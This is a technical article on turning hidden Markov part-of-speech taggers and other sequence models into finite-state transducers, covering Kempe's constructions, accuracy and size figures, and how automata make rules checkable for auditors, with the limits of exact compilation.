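# Finite automata as checkable versions of trained sequence models: exact compilation, approximation and the loss of rare behaviour

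## Tagging models, neural networks and finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. A sequence model is a trained statistical model that reads or produces a string of symbols. Examples include part-of-speech taggers, which label each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, and the language models behind chatbots. Since Michael Rabin and Dana Scott's 1959 paper, computer scientists have known how to answer many questions about a finite automaton by calculation, with answers that hold for every string the machine could read. No comparably convenient method exists for trained neural networks, so researchers have converted sequence models into automata to study, speed up or check them. The conversion is exact for some statistical taggers, but for other taggers and nearly all neural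 networks the automaton is an approximation, which may match the model on ordinary text and differ from it on unusual text. This matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a model follows some rule and may have only the automaton to examine.

### Automata, transducers and weights

*Automata Theory* (Esparza and Blondin, 2023) gives a small example of a machine with three states that accepts binary multiples of three of any length. It reads the digits from left to right, and its state (0, 1 or 2) is the remainder when the number read so far is divided by three. Reading a 0 doubles that number, and reading a 1 doubles it and adds one, so from state 1 a 0 leads to state 2 and a 1 leads to state 0. The machine starts in state 0 and accepts only if it ends there. On 110, which is six, it passes through states 1, 0 and 0 and accepts.

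A finite automaton consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet of input symbols, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol. Its language is the set of strings it accepts. A nondeterministic automaton may have several next states for the same state and symbol, and it accepts a string if at least one of its possible runs on that string ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, but the equivalent may need exponentially more states. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs n + 1 states to recognize the strings of a's and b's whose nth letter from the end is an a, while a deterministic one needs at least 2ⁿ.

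A transducer is a finite automaton that also writes output. For example, a three-state transducer can read word classes and write tags. When it reads the class [ADJ,NOUN] (a word that may be an adjective or a noun) in its start state, it can either write ADJ and go to a state where only a noun can follow, or write NOUN and go to a state where only a verb can follow. In both cases, the next word returns it to the start state. The transducer is nondeterministic because the first word alone does not determine its tag.

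A transducer is sequential if each input symbol determines its next state and output. A sequential version of the same mapping needs only two states. On [ADJ,NOUN] the machine writes nothing and moves to its second state, and on the next word it writes both tags and returns to the first, so its output is delayed by one word. Mohri, in *Finite-State Transducers in Language and Speech Processing*, gives a function for which no fixed delay is enough. It turns a string of x's into equally many a's if the length is even and into b's if the length is odd. A sequential machine would have to reach the end of the string before writing its first letter, and the string can be too long for the machine's memory. Sequential transducers are still attractive because their running time depends on the length of the input and not on the size of the machine.

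A weighted automaton carries numbers on its transitions. The weight of a string is the product of the numbers along the path that reads it, or the sum of these products if several paths read it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, draw a weather model with the states hot, cold and warm. With a probability of 0.1 of starting hot and 0.6 of staying hot, four hot days in a row have probability 0.1 × 0.6³, or 0.0216. The sequence cold, hot, cold, hot has probability 0.7 × 0.1³, or 0.0007. A bigram language model, which predicts each word from the one before it, has exactly this form. Pereira and Riley, in *Speech Recognition by Composition of Weighted Finite Automata*, represented both pronunciation dictionaries and language models as weighted automata and joined them with a single algorithm.

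### The hidden Markov tagger

Tagging is harder than looking words up. In the *Wall Street Journal* corpus that Jurafsky and Martin use, only 14% of distinct words can take more than one tag, but those words are common and make up 55% of running text. A tagger that always picks a word's most frequent tag gets about 92% of English words right, and good taggers reach about 97%.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats the tags as a hidden chain in which each tag follows the previous one with a fixed probability and emits an observed symbol with a fixed probability. The model is first-order when each tag depends only on the tag immediately before it. These probabilities can be estimated by counting in tagged text. For example, modal verbs occur 13,124 times in the corpus and are followed by a base-form verb in 10,471 of those cases, so the transition from modal to base-form verb has probability 0.80.

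The observed symbols can be the words themselves. In 1997 Kempe, in *Finite State Transducers Approximating Hidden Markov Models*, used ambiguity classes instead. An ambiguity class is the set of tags that a word may take according to the lexicon, treated as one input symbol. "Share" becomes [NN,VB], noun or verb, and so does every other word with the same two options. Kempe's English tagger had 74 tags and 297 classes, a far smaller input alphabet than the vocabulary of English. For a class sequence C = c₁…cₙ and a tag sequence T = t₁…tₙ, the model assigns the joint probability

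p(C, T) = π(t₁) · b(c₁|t₁) · ∏ᵢ₌₂ⁿ a(tᵢ|tᵢ₋₁) · b(cᵢ|tᵢ)

where π is the probability of a tag at the start of a sentence, a is the transition probability from one tag to the next, and b is the probability that a tag emits a given class.

The tagger outputs the Viterbi path, the most probable tag sequence for the input. The Viterbi algorithm finds this path without listing all sequences. At each word, it keeps only the most probable path ending in each possible tag, with a pointer to the previous tag. At the end of the sentence, it picks the most probable remaining path and follows the pointers back.

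Jurafsky and Martin's example, "Janet will back the bill", shows why the pointers matter. "Will" is tagged as a modal. "Back" could then be a base verb, with transition and emission probabilities of 0.7968 and 0.000672, or an adverb, with 0.1698 and 0.010446. The products are 0.00054 for the verb and 0.00177 for the adverb, so the adverb leads by more than three to one. The next word, "the", is a determiner. Determiners follow base verbs with probability 0.2231 and adverbs with probability 0.0479, which brings the products to 0.00012 and 0.00008, so the verb now has the higher score. A machine that had to tag "back" on reaching it, using only the score so far, would have wrongly chosen the adverb.

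Taggers are difficult to convert because the weights have to be removed. As Kempe notes, an HMM is identical to a weighted transducer, and writing it as one is straightforward, but tagging with that transducer still requires comparing the weights of whole paths. Kempe wanted a sequential transducer without weights, in which those comparisons had already been made, and the constructions that produce one are usually approximate.

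### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent neural network also reads one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It keeps a hidden vector, a list of numbers, and at each step computes a new one from the old vector and the current token: hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where the function g is learned in training. *Attention and the Transformer Architecture* (Minneker, 2026) contrasts this sequential processing with the transformer, the design that replaced it. The hidden vector serves as the network's state, like the state of an automaton, and on a real computer it can take only finitely many values. But a vector of a hundred 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰⁰ possible bit patterns, so finiteness by itself does not make the states practical to examine.

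*Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer has no running state of fixed size. It stores a vector for each token, so the store grows with the text, which makes a transformer look less like an automaton than a recurrent network does. To update the vector at one position, a layer computes a score sⱼ for every earlier position j, turns the scores into weights that sum to one by the softmax formula, wⱼ = e^sⱼ / Σₖ e^sₖ, and mixes in the earlier vectors in those proportions. This operation is called attention, and the restriction to earlier positions is called masking. After a stack of such layers, the last vector yields a probability for each possible next token. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) considers an idealised kind of transformer in which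 attention averages over the top-scoring positions and the network has no information about word order. It reports that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether it accepts any string at all.

### One check, worked through

The same question is easy to answer for a finite automaton, and many other questions reduce to it. Take a toy tagger with two input classes, [DET] for determiners and [NOUN,VERB] for words that can be either. It is a sequential transducer with two states, V and N, and starts in V. In state V, it tags a [NOUN,VERB] word as VERB and stays in V, or tags a determiner as DET and moves to N. In state N, it tags a [NOUN,VERB] word as NOUN or a determiner as DET, and moves to V in either case. It correctly tags "the cook plans the trip" as DET NOUN VERB DET NOUN.

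The rule to check is that a VERB tag never directly follows a DET tag. A second automaton, with three states, reads the tags and detects violations. It starts in state *clear*, moves to *det* when it reads DET, and returns to *clear* when it reads NOUN. It stays in *clear* if it reads VERB there, but reading VERB in *det* moves it to *bad*, which it never leaves. *Bad* is its accepting state, so the automaton accepts exactly the tag sequences that break the rule.

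Now run the two machines in step, the rule automaton reading what the tagger writes. The combined machine has pairs of states, one from each. Esparza and Blondin define this product for automata that read the same string; Mohri's composition does the same where one machine's output is the other's input. Starting from the pair (V, clear), the search lists every pair it can reach:

| Pair | Input [DET] | Input [NOUN,VERB] |
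|---|---|---|
| (V, clear) | writes DET, goes to (N, det) | writes VERB, stays at (V, clear) |
| (N, det) | writes DET, goes to (V, det) | writes NOUN, goes to (V, clear) |
| (V, det) | writes DET, goes to (N, det) | writes VERB, goes to (V, bad) |

The pair (V, bad) is reachable, so the tagger can break the rule. The path to that pair gives a counterexample with two determiners followed by an ambiguous word, as in "all the plans". Making the tagger stay in N when it reads a determiner fixes this. A second search then reaches only (V, clear) and (N, det). Neither pair is bad, which proves that the repaired tagger obeys the rule on inputs of every length.

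The search is a test for emptiness. An automaton's language is empty exactly when no accepting state is reachable from the start, and a program can check this in time proportional to the size of the machine. A similar search can test inclusion, meaning that one automaton accepts only strings that another also accepts. The program builds the product of the two automata and looks for a reachable pair of states in which the first accepts and the second does not. If both are deterministic, with m and n states, there are at most m × n pairs. If the second is nondeterministic, the test can take exponential time, because the general problem is PSPACE-complete and nobody expects a fast algorithm for it. Rules are usually small, and an auditor can avoid this problem by writing them as deterministic automata.

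Real taggers are easily small enough to check this way. Among Kempe's English transducers that use the context of neighbouring words, the smallest has 71 states, and the largest has 92,463 states and 13.7 million transitions. Pairing their states with those of the three-state rule above gives at most 213 pairs for the smallest and 277,389 for the largest, where the search follows about 41 million transitions at worst. Esparza and Blondin describe automata with tens of millions of states as ordinary in program verification. Checking ten rules of this kind takes ten searches, since each rule can have its own product with the tagger. Combining all ten into one machine first could multiply the tagger's states by 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

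A test on real text measures how often the tagger is right, which a reachability search cannot do, but even a clean result does not show what the tagger does on sequences missing from the text. Kempe's English test set had 19,934 words, so it contained fewer than 20,000 runs of three consecutive classes, out of about 26 million that 297 classes allow. Most of those 26 million would never occur in English. Esparza and Blondin give the example of a four-state automaton that could be mistaken for a recogniser of binary multiples of three. It accepts the first ten multiples, 0 to 27, but rejects 30, so ten tests in ascending order would all pass. The inclusion check finds 30 by searching a product of at most twelve pairs of states.

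In the toy example the automaton was the tagger, so the verdict applied to the tagger directly. Usually the automaton is a stand-in that someone checks instead of the model. It may be compiled from the model's known parameters, or extracted from a neural network's hidden states or its answers to queries. Whoever checks it needs to know whether it gives the same output as the model on every string and, if not, on which strings the two differ and how likely one of those strings is to turn up in use. They also need to know whether a verdict on the automaton carries over to the model. A proof that the automaton never writes a verb after a determiner does not establish the same for the model if the two differ on "all the plans".

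## Turning a hidden Markov tagger into a transducer

Whether a transducer can stand in for a tagger depends partly on its builder's aim. Kempe wrote in 1997 that his transducers should tag as accurately as possible, and that behaving like the HMM was not the aim. He started from an HMM because training and converting one takes little manual work. If a transducer departed from the HMM and corrected one of its errors, that served his aim, but an auditor examining the transducer in place of the HMM would have to count it as a mismatch.

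Kempe's patent on his methods, *Finite state data structures with paths representing paired strings of tags* (2004), gives two reasons for the conversion. A transducer without weights is faster because it has no probabilities to compare. Composition can also merge it with transducers that correct common errors or pick out noun phrases, producing a single transducer that does all of these tasks.

He devised three constructions, and a single sentence, "The poor need the money", shows how they differ. The lexicon turns it into the classes [DET] [ADJ,NOUN] [NOUN,VERB] [DET] [NOUN] [END], where the last class is the full stop. The correct tags are DET NOUN VERB DET NOUN END, and only "poor" and "need" leave any choice. Suppose that an HMM has these invented transition probabilities, with a dash where the example needs no number:

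| Previous tag | to ADJ | to NOUN | to VERB | to DET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DET | 0.3 | 0.6 | – | – |
| ADJ | – | 0.7 | 0.02 | – |
| NOUN | – | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| VERB | – | – | – | 0.4 |

Suppose also that the class [ADJ,NOUN] has probability 0.4 given an adjective and 0.1 given a noun, that [NOUN,VERB] has probability 0.2 given a noun and 0.4 given a verb, and that a determiner always emits [DET].

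### The n-type: one tag at a time

The n-type machine picks each tag based on the current class and the previous tag, and never revises a choice. Kempe builds it with a start state and one state for each pair of a class and a tag in that class. Every state has one outgoing transition for each class c, leading to the pair of c and its tag t with the highest value of a(t|t′) · b(c|t), where t′ is the tag of the state the transition leaves. For transitions from the start state, the initial probability π(t) replaces a(t|t′). Each transition reads the class and writes the tag of the state it enters.

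This gives more states than necessary. The next choice depends on the previous tag, not the class it came from, so all states with the same tag behave alike and standard minimisation merges them. For 36 tags, the result has 37 states, one per tag plus the start state. Each state has 181 transitions, one per class, for a total of 6,697.

On the example sentence, the machine writes DET for "the" and then scores "poor". This word gets 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 as an adjective and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 as a noun, so the machine writes ADJ. After an adjective, "need" gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 as a noun and 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 as a verb, so the machine writes NOUN. These tags make "the poor need" a noun phrase, like "the poor result". The determiner that follows makes this reading unlikely, but by then the machine has written both wrong tags.

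Kempe calls this version n1 because it approximates a first-order HMM. An n2 machine, for a second-order HMM, would label each state with the last two tags. An n0 machine uses no context, so it needs only one state.

### The s-type: storing whole stretches

The s-type machine avoids such errors by tagging longer stretches of text in advance with the Viterbi algorithm. It relies on words with only one possible tag, which Kempe calls barriers. Each factor in a first-order HMM's joint probability involves at most two neighbouring tags. If the tag at position k is certain, the product therefore splits into a part that depends only on the tags before k and a part that depends only on the tags after it. Maximising each part separately then gives the same answer as maximising the whole product.

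He cuts each sentence after every barrier. A stretch then consists of any number of ambiguous classes, possibly none, followed by one unambiguous class. Sentence-final punctuation is always unambiguous, so the last stretch is always complete. The first ambiguous word in a stretch also depends on the tag just before it, so each stretch after the first carries a copy of the preceding unambiguous class. In the example the only stretch that matters is [DET] [ADJ,NOUN] [NOUN,VERB] [DET], where the first [DET] is the copy. It has four possible taggings:

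| "poor" | "need" | Probability of the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| ADJ | NOUN | 0.12 × 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.00084 |
| ADJ | VERB | 0.12 × 0.008 × 0.4 = 0.00038 |
| NOUN | NOUN | 0.06 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.00012 |
| NOUN | VERB | 0.06 × 0.12 × 0.4 = 0.00288 |

The correct tagging is more than three times as probable as the alternative, because determiners often follow verbs and rarely follow nouns. Kempe stores the class sequence and its most probable tags as one path of a transducer, so tagging that sequence no longer requires the probabilities.

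To assemble sentences from stored stretches, he marks each copied class with a special symbol. He then composes the collection with a constraint that allows a marked [DET] only directly after an ordinary [DET], and likewise for every other unambiguous class, so that neighbouring stretches refer to the same word where they meet. Finally, he deletes the marked symbols.

The stretches can come from a text corpus, which needs no hand-assigned tags because the lexicon supplies the classes, or from a program that generates every possible stretch up to a chosen length. Neither method covers every stretch, because a stretch may contain any number of ambiguous words. A machine built only from stored stretches rejects any sentence that contains a new one. Kempe fills the gaps with stretches from an n1 machine, adding only those whose class sequence the s-type machine does not already contain. The combined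 machine, called s+n1, tags stored stretches exactly as the HMM does and all others greedily. It tags "The poor need the money" correctly if the collection includes that sequence of four classes, and otherwise makes the same two errors as n1.

Kempe described s-type machines as sequential in 1997 and 1998 but as nonsequential in a patent. "Nonsequential" fits the construction better, because each transition writes one tag as it reads one class, even though the right tag may depend on later words. The machines' sizes also suggest that they are nonsequential. A sequential machine that accepts every class sequence needs a transition for every class in every state. The largest s+n1 machine in the 1998 tests, with 9,419 states and 181 classes, would therefore need 1.7 million transitions, but it has only 1.15 million. A reachability search still works on a nonsequential machine, provided the auditor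 first removes any states from which no run can finish.

### The b-type: overlapping windows

The s-type machine is accurate only on the stretches in its collection. *Look-Back and Look-Ahead in the Conversion of Hidden Markov Models* (Kempe, 1998) introduced the b-type machine, which treats all class sequences alike. It chooses each word's tag within a window of fixed size. The window begins with a particular tag β positions before the word (the look-back) and ends with a particular tag α positions after it (the look-ahead), with only classes in between.

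For every possible window, Kempe runs the Viterbi algorithm between the two end tags and keeps the tag it assigns to the word in question. With a look-back and look-ahead of one, written (1,1), this means choosing the tag t that maximises a(t|t₋₁) · b(c|t) · a(t₊₁|t), where t₋₁ and t₊₁ are the tags on either side. The result is a conditional instruction, for example to tag [ADJ,NOUN] as NOUN if the previous tag is DET and the next is VERB. The two ambiguous words in the example have four windows:

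| Word | Previous tag | Next tag | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor | DET | NOUN | ADJ 0.084, NOUN 0.012 | ADJ |
| poor | DET | VERB | ADJ 0.0024, NOUN 0.018 | NOUN |
| need | ADJ | DET | NOUN 0.007, VERB 0.0032 | NOUN |
| need | NOUN | DET | NOUN 0.002, VERB 0.048 | VERB |

The neighbouring tags in these windows are only assumptions, and each has to match the tag given in another window. Kempe enforces this with constraints much like those that join s-type stretches. He first allows the instructions to follow each other in any order, then composes the result with constraints that require every assumed tag, class and sentence boundary to appear at the stated distance.

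In the example, two combinations of tags satisfy the constraints, so the (1,1) machine produces both. One is the correct answer, NOUN VERB. The other is wrong but consistent, because tagging "poor" as an adjective assumes that a noun follows, and tagging "need" as a noun assumes that an adjective precedes it.

A wider window resolves this. In a (2,1) machine, the window for "need" runs from the tag DET two positions back, through the class [ADJ,NOUN], to the tag DET one position ahead. This covers everything between the two barriers, so the Viterbi algorithm makes the same comparison as in the s-type construction and chooses VERB. No window that tags "poor" as an adjective has a verb next, so "poor" must be a noun, and only the correct output remains.

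A b-type machine with both look-back and look-ahead can give several outputs, but the HMM's answer is always among them. Each segment of the HMM's best path must be the best one between its end tags, because otherwise replacing it would give a better path overall. Every window along the best path therefore agrees with it. Machines with only look-back or only look-ahead always give a single output, and the (1,0) machine is identical to n1. When a tagger needs one answer, Kempe keeps the first one the program finds, which is effectively a random choice.

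The overlap problem arises because the windows have tags at their ends. *Unsupervised Training of a Finite-State Sliding-Window Part-of-Speech Tagger* (Sánchez-Villamil, Forcada and Carrasco, 2004) presents a different kind of tagger, which uses only the classes of neighbouring words and can be converted into a transducer without approximation.

### Accuracy, size and speed

For the 1998 tests, Kempe trained the HMM on 19,944 words of English and tested it and the transducers on another 19,934. He also merged the 74 tags to obtain smaller sets. These are the main results for 36 tags and 181 classes, with speeds measured on a Sun Ultra 2 workstation:

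| Tagger | Accuracy | States | Transitions | Words per second | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM | 97.35% | – | – | 4,834 | – |
| n1, or b-type (1,0) | 95.16% | 37 | 6,697 | 26,585 | 11 s |
| b-type (0,1) | 93.69% | 252 | 40,243 | 19,939 | 12 s |
| b-type (2,0) | 95.32% | 3,663 | 663,003 | 21,268 | 4 h 11 min |
| b-type (1,1) | 95.78% | 3,514 | 640,336 | 16,360 | 56 s |
| b-type (2,1) | 97.34% | 54,578 | 8,402,055 | 15,191 | 2 h 17 min |
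| s+n1, from 1 million words | 97.33% | 9,419 | 1,154,225 | 19,939 | 22 min |

The greedy n1 machine is 5.5 times as fast as the HMM, but it makes about 965 errors on the test text, compared with about 528 for the HMM. Adding only look-back hardly helps, since the (2,0) machine has about a hundred times as many states as n1 and is only 0.16 percentage points more accurate. Accuracy comes close to the HMM's only when the window extends in both directions and covers at least two classes. The (2,1) machine and the full s+n1 machine both come within 0.02 points of the HMM, or about four words in the test text, and are still at least three times as fast.

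Two taggers can be almost equally accurate but make their errors on different words, so Kempe also measured how often each transducer gave the same tag as the HMM. The accuracy of the two-sided b-type machines depends partly on chance, because they can give more than one answer for a sentence. The (1,1) machine did this for about 21% of the 877 test sentences, with up to eight answers for a few. The (2,1) machine did it for only two sentences (0.23%).

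The s+n1 machine matches the b-type's accuracy with about a sixth of the states because its states represent stretches that occur in real text, while the b-type's must cover every possible window. With 36 tags and 181 classes, the number of windows of size (2,1) is 36² × 181², or about 42 million, and Kempe's method runs the Viterbi algorithm on each. A (3,1) window adds another class, which raises the number to 7.7 billion. The (3,1) machine was too large to compute on a workstation with 512 megabytes of memory, except for a set of nine tags. For 45 or 74 tags, Kempe could not build even the (2,1) machine.

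Merging tags makes the machine smaller but limits what an auditor can check. If the smaller tag set combines singular and plural nouns, for example, the auditor cannot use the output to check a rule about number agreement.

Kempe's 1997 tests used the full set of 74 tags. The HMM scored 96.77% and n1 scored 94.19%. The n0 machine scored only 83.53%, well below the roughly 92% achieved by always choosing each word's most frequent tag. This is probably partly because n0 compares how often each tag emits the class, rather than how often the class takes each tag, and so favours rare tags that occur in few classes.

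An s+n1 machine built from 100,000 words of text was 95.05% accurate. Including every possible stretch of up to three classes raised accuracy to 95.95%, but the resulting 92,463-state machine took 47 hours to build and tagged 4,870 words per second, hardly more than the HMM's 4,590. A machine built from the stretches that occurred more than once in a million words was almost as accurate (95.67%), had only 2,049 states and took seven minutes to build. Most of the three-class stretches evidently did not improve accuracy on ordinary English. In 1998, an s+n1 machine for 74 tags, built from every stretch in a million words, reached 96.76%, compared with 96.78% for the HMM.

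Greedy tagging loses more accuracy in some languages than in others. In the 1997 tests, n1 scored 3.2 points below the HMM in Dutch and 3.1 below it in German, but only 0.5 below it in French. The s+n1 machines built from 100,000 words recovered part of the loss in all six languages Kempe tried.

### Two transducers in opposite directions

Kempe's *Part-of-Speech Tagging with Two Sequential Transducers* later introduced a more efficient way to use context on both sides of a word. The first transducer reads the sentence from left to right and removes unlikely tags from each class. The second reads the result from right to left and selects one tag per word. Both are sequential, so neither follows several paths at once.

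Kempe built this pair directly from counts in a hand-tagged corpus, without an HMM. For a word of class c whose predecessor has the reduced class r, the first transducer's construction scores each tag t as

P(t) ≈ p(t|r) · p(t|c) / p(t)

The formula treats the two pieces of context as independent evidence. It divides by p(t) because both factors in the numerator reflect how common the tag is. Tags that score below a fixed fraction of the best tag's score drop out. The remaining tags form the reduced class, which also records their approximate probabilities. For example, the pair [NOUN,VERB] might have three versions, each a separate symbol, with noun probabilities of 0.89, 0.57 and 0.09. The second transducer is built using the same formula, with the following word's tag in place of r and the current word's reduced class in place of c.

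In "The poor need the money", the second transducer has already tagged the later "the" as a determiner when it reaches "need". It can then tag "need" as VERB and, after that, "poor" as NOUN, as long as the first transducer kept those options, because the second cannot restore a tag that the first removed.

In tests on English, German and Spanish, the pair tagged an average of 45,600 words per second, against 4,360 for a commercial HMM tagger. The HMM tagger's average accuracy was 97.43%. Kempe gives 96.97% for the pair, but this seems to be a typo, since his figures for the three languages (96.54%, 96.79% and 97.05%) average 96.79%. The two transducers together had 488 states on average.

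Kempe's patent describes a refined version and compares it with s+n1 machines on the same three languages. Its first pass drops a tag with a middling score only if the left context distinguishes that tag from its rivals better than the right context does. The pair scored 96.80% with 546 states, while s+n1 machines built from a million words scored 96.73% with 12,328 states and ran at about half the speed. The pair also fitted its training text more closely than the HMM did, scoring 98.71% on it against the HMM's 98.42%.

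An auditor cannot directly run a reachability search on two machines that read in opposite directions, but can combine them into one. Reversing every transition of the second transducer makes it read from left to right, but also makes it nondeterministic. Composition then joins it to the first. The English pair in Kempe's article has 615 states in total, so the combined machine has at most 94,556 states, about as many as the largest of the 1997 transducers. This tagger is also not built from an HMM, so any finding about the combined machine applies directly to the tagger in use.

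## When a finite automaton can reproduce the model exactly

A weighted automaton with one state per tag and a start state can reproduce an HMM's probabilities exactly. Reproducing the tagger's choice of the most probable tags takes an unweighted transducer, and for some HMMs no such transducer exists.

A small HMM shows where the boundary lies. It has two tags, A and B, which are equally likely at the start. At each later step, the tag stays the same with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. Tag A emits the symbol x with probability 2/3 and y with probability 1/3, and B does the reverse. For the string xy, the taggings AA and BB each have probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 2/9, or 0.089, while AB has 0.044 and BA has 0.011. The weighted automaton sums these to 0.233, the probability of the string, and the same few states do this for strings of any length. The tagger instead outputs the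 most probable tagging, and here AA and BB tie. Suppose it breaks ties in favour of A.

The Viterbi algorithm keeps one score for each tag, and only the ratio of the two scores affects later choices. Reading an x doubles the ratio in A's favour, and reading a y halves it. Staying on a tag has probability 0.8 and switching has probability 0.2, a factor of four. Once A's score is at least four times B's, the best path to either tag at the next position therefore comes from A, and the tagger can discard the path that ended in B. The ratio it carries forward is then 4:1, however large A's lead was. The same applies to B at 1:4. Lember and Koloydenko (2007), in *Infinite Viterbi alignments in the two state hidden Markov models*, derive such limits for every two-tag HMM in which switching is possible. They show that for almost every infinite sequence the model generates, the ratio passes these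 limits infinitely often. Each time, the tagger can fix all tags so far and clear its memory.

### Unambiguous words

Suppose the alphabet also contains unambiguous symbols, each of which only one tag can emit. These are the barriers in Kempe's s-type construction. After reading one, the automaton no longer needs to remember the symbols before it.

With two unambiguous and two ambiguous symbols, if every string begins and ends with an unambiguous symbol and has at most three ambiguous ones in a row, only 2 × 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 60 different stretches can occur between neighbouring unambiguous symbols. A transducer that stores the HMM's best tagging of each stretch reproduces the HMM exactly. Raising the limit to 20 increases the number of stretches to 8.4 million. Kempe's s-type transducer differs from the HMM only because real text has no such limit.

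A word that both tags can emit may also clear the memory if it favours one of them strongly enough. *Existence of infinite Viterbi path for pairwise Markov models* (Lember and Sova, 2017) gives a general condition for this. In the example, the word has to be at least 16 times as likely under A as under B, to make up for the lower probability of switching to A and back. Weaker evidence can add up, so four x's in a row always clear the memory.

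### Two passes in opposite directions

Without such resets, the right tag for a symbol can depend on another symbol any distance away. In (xy)ⁿx, which is n copies of xy followed by an x, the ratio alternates between 2:1 and 1:1 and ends at 2:1. It never reaches 4:1 or 1:4, so switching tags is never worthwhile, and the tagger outputs all A's. If the last symbol is a y instead, the ratio ends at 1:2 and the tagger outputs all B's, so the first tag depends on the last symbol. A tagger that looks ahead by a fixed number of symbols gives the first symbol the same tag in both strings once n is large enough, so it gets one of them wrong.

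No sequential transducer can reproduce this HMM either, even if it delays its output. This follows from a theorem by Christian Choffrut, which Roche and Schabes use in their work on rule-based taggers, *Deterministic Part-of-Speech Tagging with Finite-State Transducers*. If a sequential transducer reads two strings that differ only in their last few symbols, its outputs can differ only in a bounded number of symbols at the end. Here, changing one input symbol changes all 2n + 1 output symbols.

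Two passes over the string are enough, though. The first pass reads from left to right and writes down the ratio at each position. It needs only five states, for the ratios 1:4, 1:2, 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1, because anything more extreme has the same effect as 4:1 or 1:4. The second pass reads the ratios from right to left. It gives the last symbol the tag with the higher score. At each earlier position it writes A if the ratio is at least 4:1, writes B if it is at most 1:4, and otherwise copies the tag it has just written. On yyyxxx the two passes produce the following:

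| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | y | y | y | x | x | x |
| Ratio of A's score to B's | 1:2 | 1:4 | 1:8 | 1:2 | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| Tag | B | B | B | A | A | A |

At the end A has the higher score, so the last tag is A, and positions 5 and 4 get the same tag. At position 3 the ratio is 1:8, so the tag is B whatever follows. This tagging is correct because one switch lowers the score by a factor of four, while tagging all three y's as A would lower it by a factor of eight.

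The second pass needs a start state and one state for each tag. Combining the two passes like Kempe's pair of transducers therefore gives a single nondeterministic transducer with at most 15 states. Unlike Kempe's pair, this transducer reproduces an HMM exactly.

Strings like (xy)ⁿx are rare in random text. Šrámek, Brejová and Vinař (2007), in *On-line Viterbi Algorithm and Its Relationship to Random Walks*, analysed this kind of symmetric HMM to find out how much memory the Viterbi algorithm needs. If x and y are equally likely at every position, the average wait for the next reset in this example is three symbols. By their formula, the longest wait in a text of N symbols is about 2 log₂ N, or roughly 40 for a million symbols. A tagger that looks 50 symbols ahead would probably tag a million random symbols without a mistake, but it would mistag at least one of (xy)³⁰x and (xy)³⁰y.

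### When the tagger has to count

If switching is impossible, only two taggings remain, all A's and all B's. The tagger outputs all A's when the string has at least as many x's as y's, and one tag's lead over the other can grow without limit.

No finite automaton can make this comparison. Suppose one with k states could. As it reads k + 1 x's, it must enter the same state after two different numbers of x's, say i and j, with i < j. If j y's follow, it ends in the same state in both cases and gives the same output. But the string with j x's is a tie, which goes to A, while the string with i x's has more y's and goes to B. Nondeterminism and a second pass do not help, because a finite automaton can always recognize the set of inputs for which a finite-state transducer outputs only A's. The weighted automaton for this HMM is still tiny and gives every probability correctly.

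Lember and Sova use the same HMM as an example. In almost every infinite sequence it generates, one symbol eventually takes a permanent lead and the tags stop changing, but the tagger can never determine that this has happened, because enough symbols of the other kind would reverse the result. In another of their examples, the model can also move from the two tags to hidden states that emit both symbols at random. The most probable path still assigns one tag to the whole string, but the leading symbol changes infinitely often, so even the first tag never settles.

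### Unequal evidence

The two-pass construction worked because doubling and halving kept returning the ratio to the same few values. Now suppose that switching is possible again, and that x is still twice as likely under A as under B, but y is three times as likely under B as under A. Between resets, i x's and j y's multiply the ratio by 2ⁱ/3ʲ. Each pair (i, j) gives a different fraction, so the ratio can take infinitely many values between 1:4 and 4:1.

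A finite machine would have to treat some of these values alike, but any two that lie close together can lead to different outputs. Fractions of the form 2ⁱ/3ʲ come arbitrarily close to any positive number, so some continuation takes one ratio just above 1:1 and leaves the other just below it. Some ordering of the x's and y's in that continuation keeps both ratios away from the limits throughout. The last tag is then A after one beginning and B after the other, so no finite-state transducer, with one pass or two, gives the right output on every string for this HMM either.

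The number of ratios stays finite if the logarithms of the evidence ratios are all whole multiples of one number, as they are for 2 and 1/2, or for 4 and 1/8. Probabilities estimated by counting words in a corpus will almost never meet this condition. Šrámek and colleagues had the same difficulty when they analysed memory use. Their random walk took steps of equal size in the symmetric model, but in other two-state models the steps can be any real numbers. For those models, the researchers could only conjecture that the longest wait still grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

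An exact transducer for a typical trained HMM is therefore possible only on a restricted set of inputs, such as those with a limit on consecutive ambiguous words. For other inputs, the transducer has to round the ratio. If the first pass stores the ratio's base-2 logarithm to the nearest hundredth, it needs 401 states to cover the range from 1:4 to 4:1. The output can be wrong only when two paths have nearly equal scores, although rounding errors add up until the next reset. A program that runs the HMM also rounds its scores, so a transducer used to audit that program would need to round in the same way.

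### Proving that a transducer equals its HMM

The outputs of a b-type machine that looks both back and ahead always include the HMM's answer. Kempe concluded that such a machine is equivalent to the HMM if it always gives exactly one output. This does not hold for machines that look in only one direction, because their single output may differ from the HMM's.

*Squaring transducers*, by Béal, Carton and colleagues, describes a construction that decides in polynomial time whether a finite transducer is single-valued, meaning that it never gives two outputs for the same input. The construction also decides whether a sequential transducer could produce the same outputs. The test for single-valuedness is simple for a b-type machine because the machine writes one tag for every class it reads. A program runs two copies of the machine on the same input and searches the reachable pairs of states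 for a step at which the copies write different tags and can both still finish. The path through any such step gives an input with two outputs. If there is no such step, the machine is single-valued and gives the same tags as the HMM on strings of every length. The number of pairs is at most the square of the number of states. This limit is 12 million for Kempe's 36-tag machine with a window of (1,1) and 3 billion for the one with a window of (2,1).

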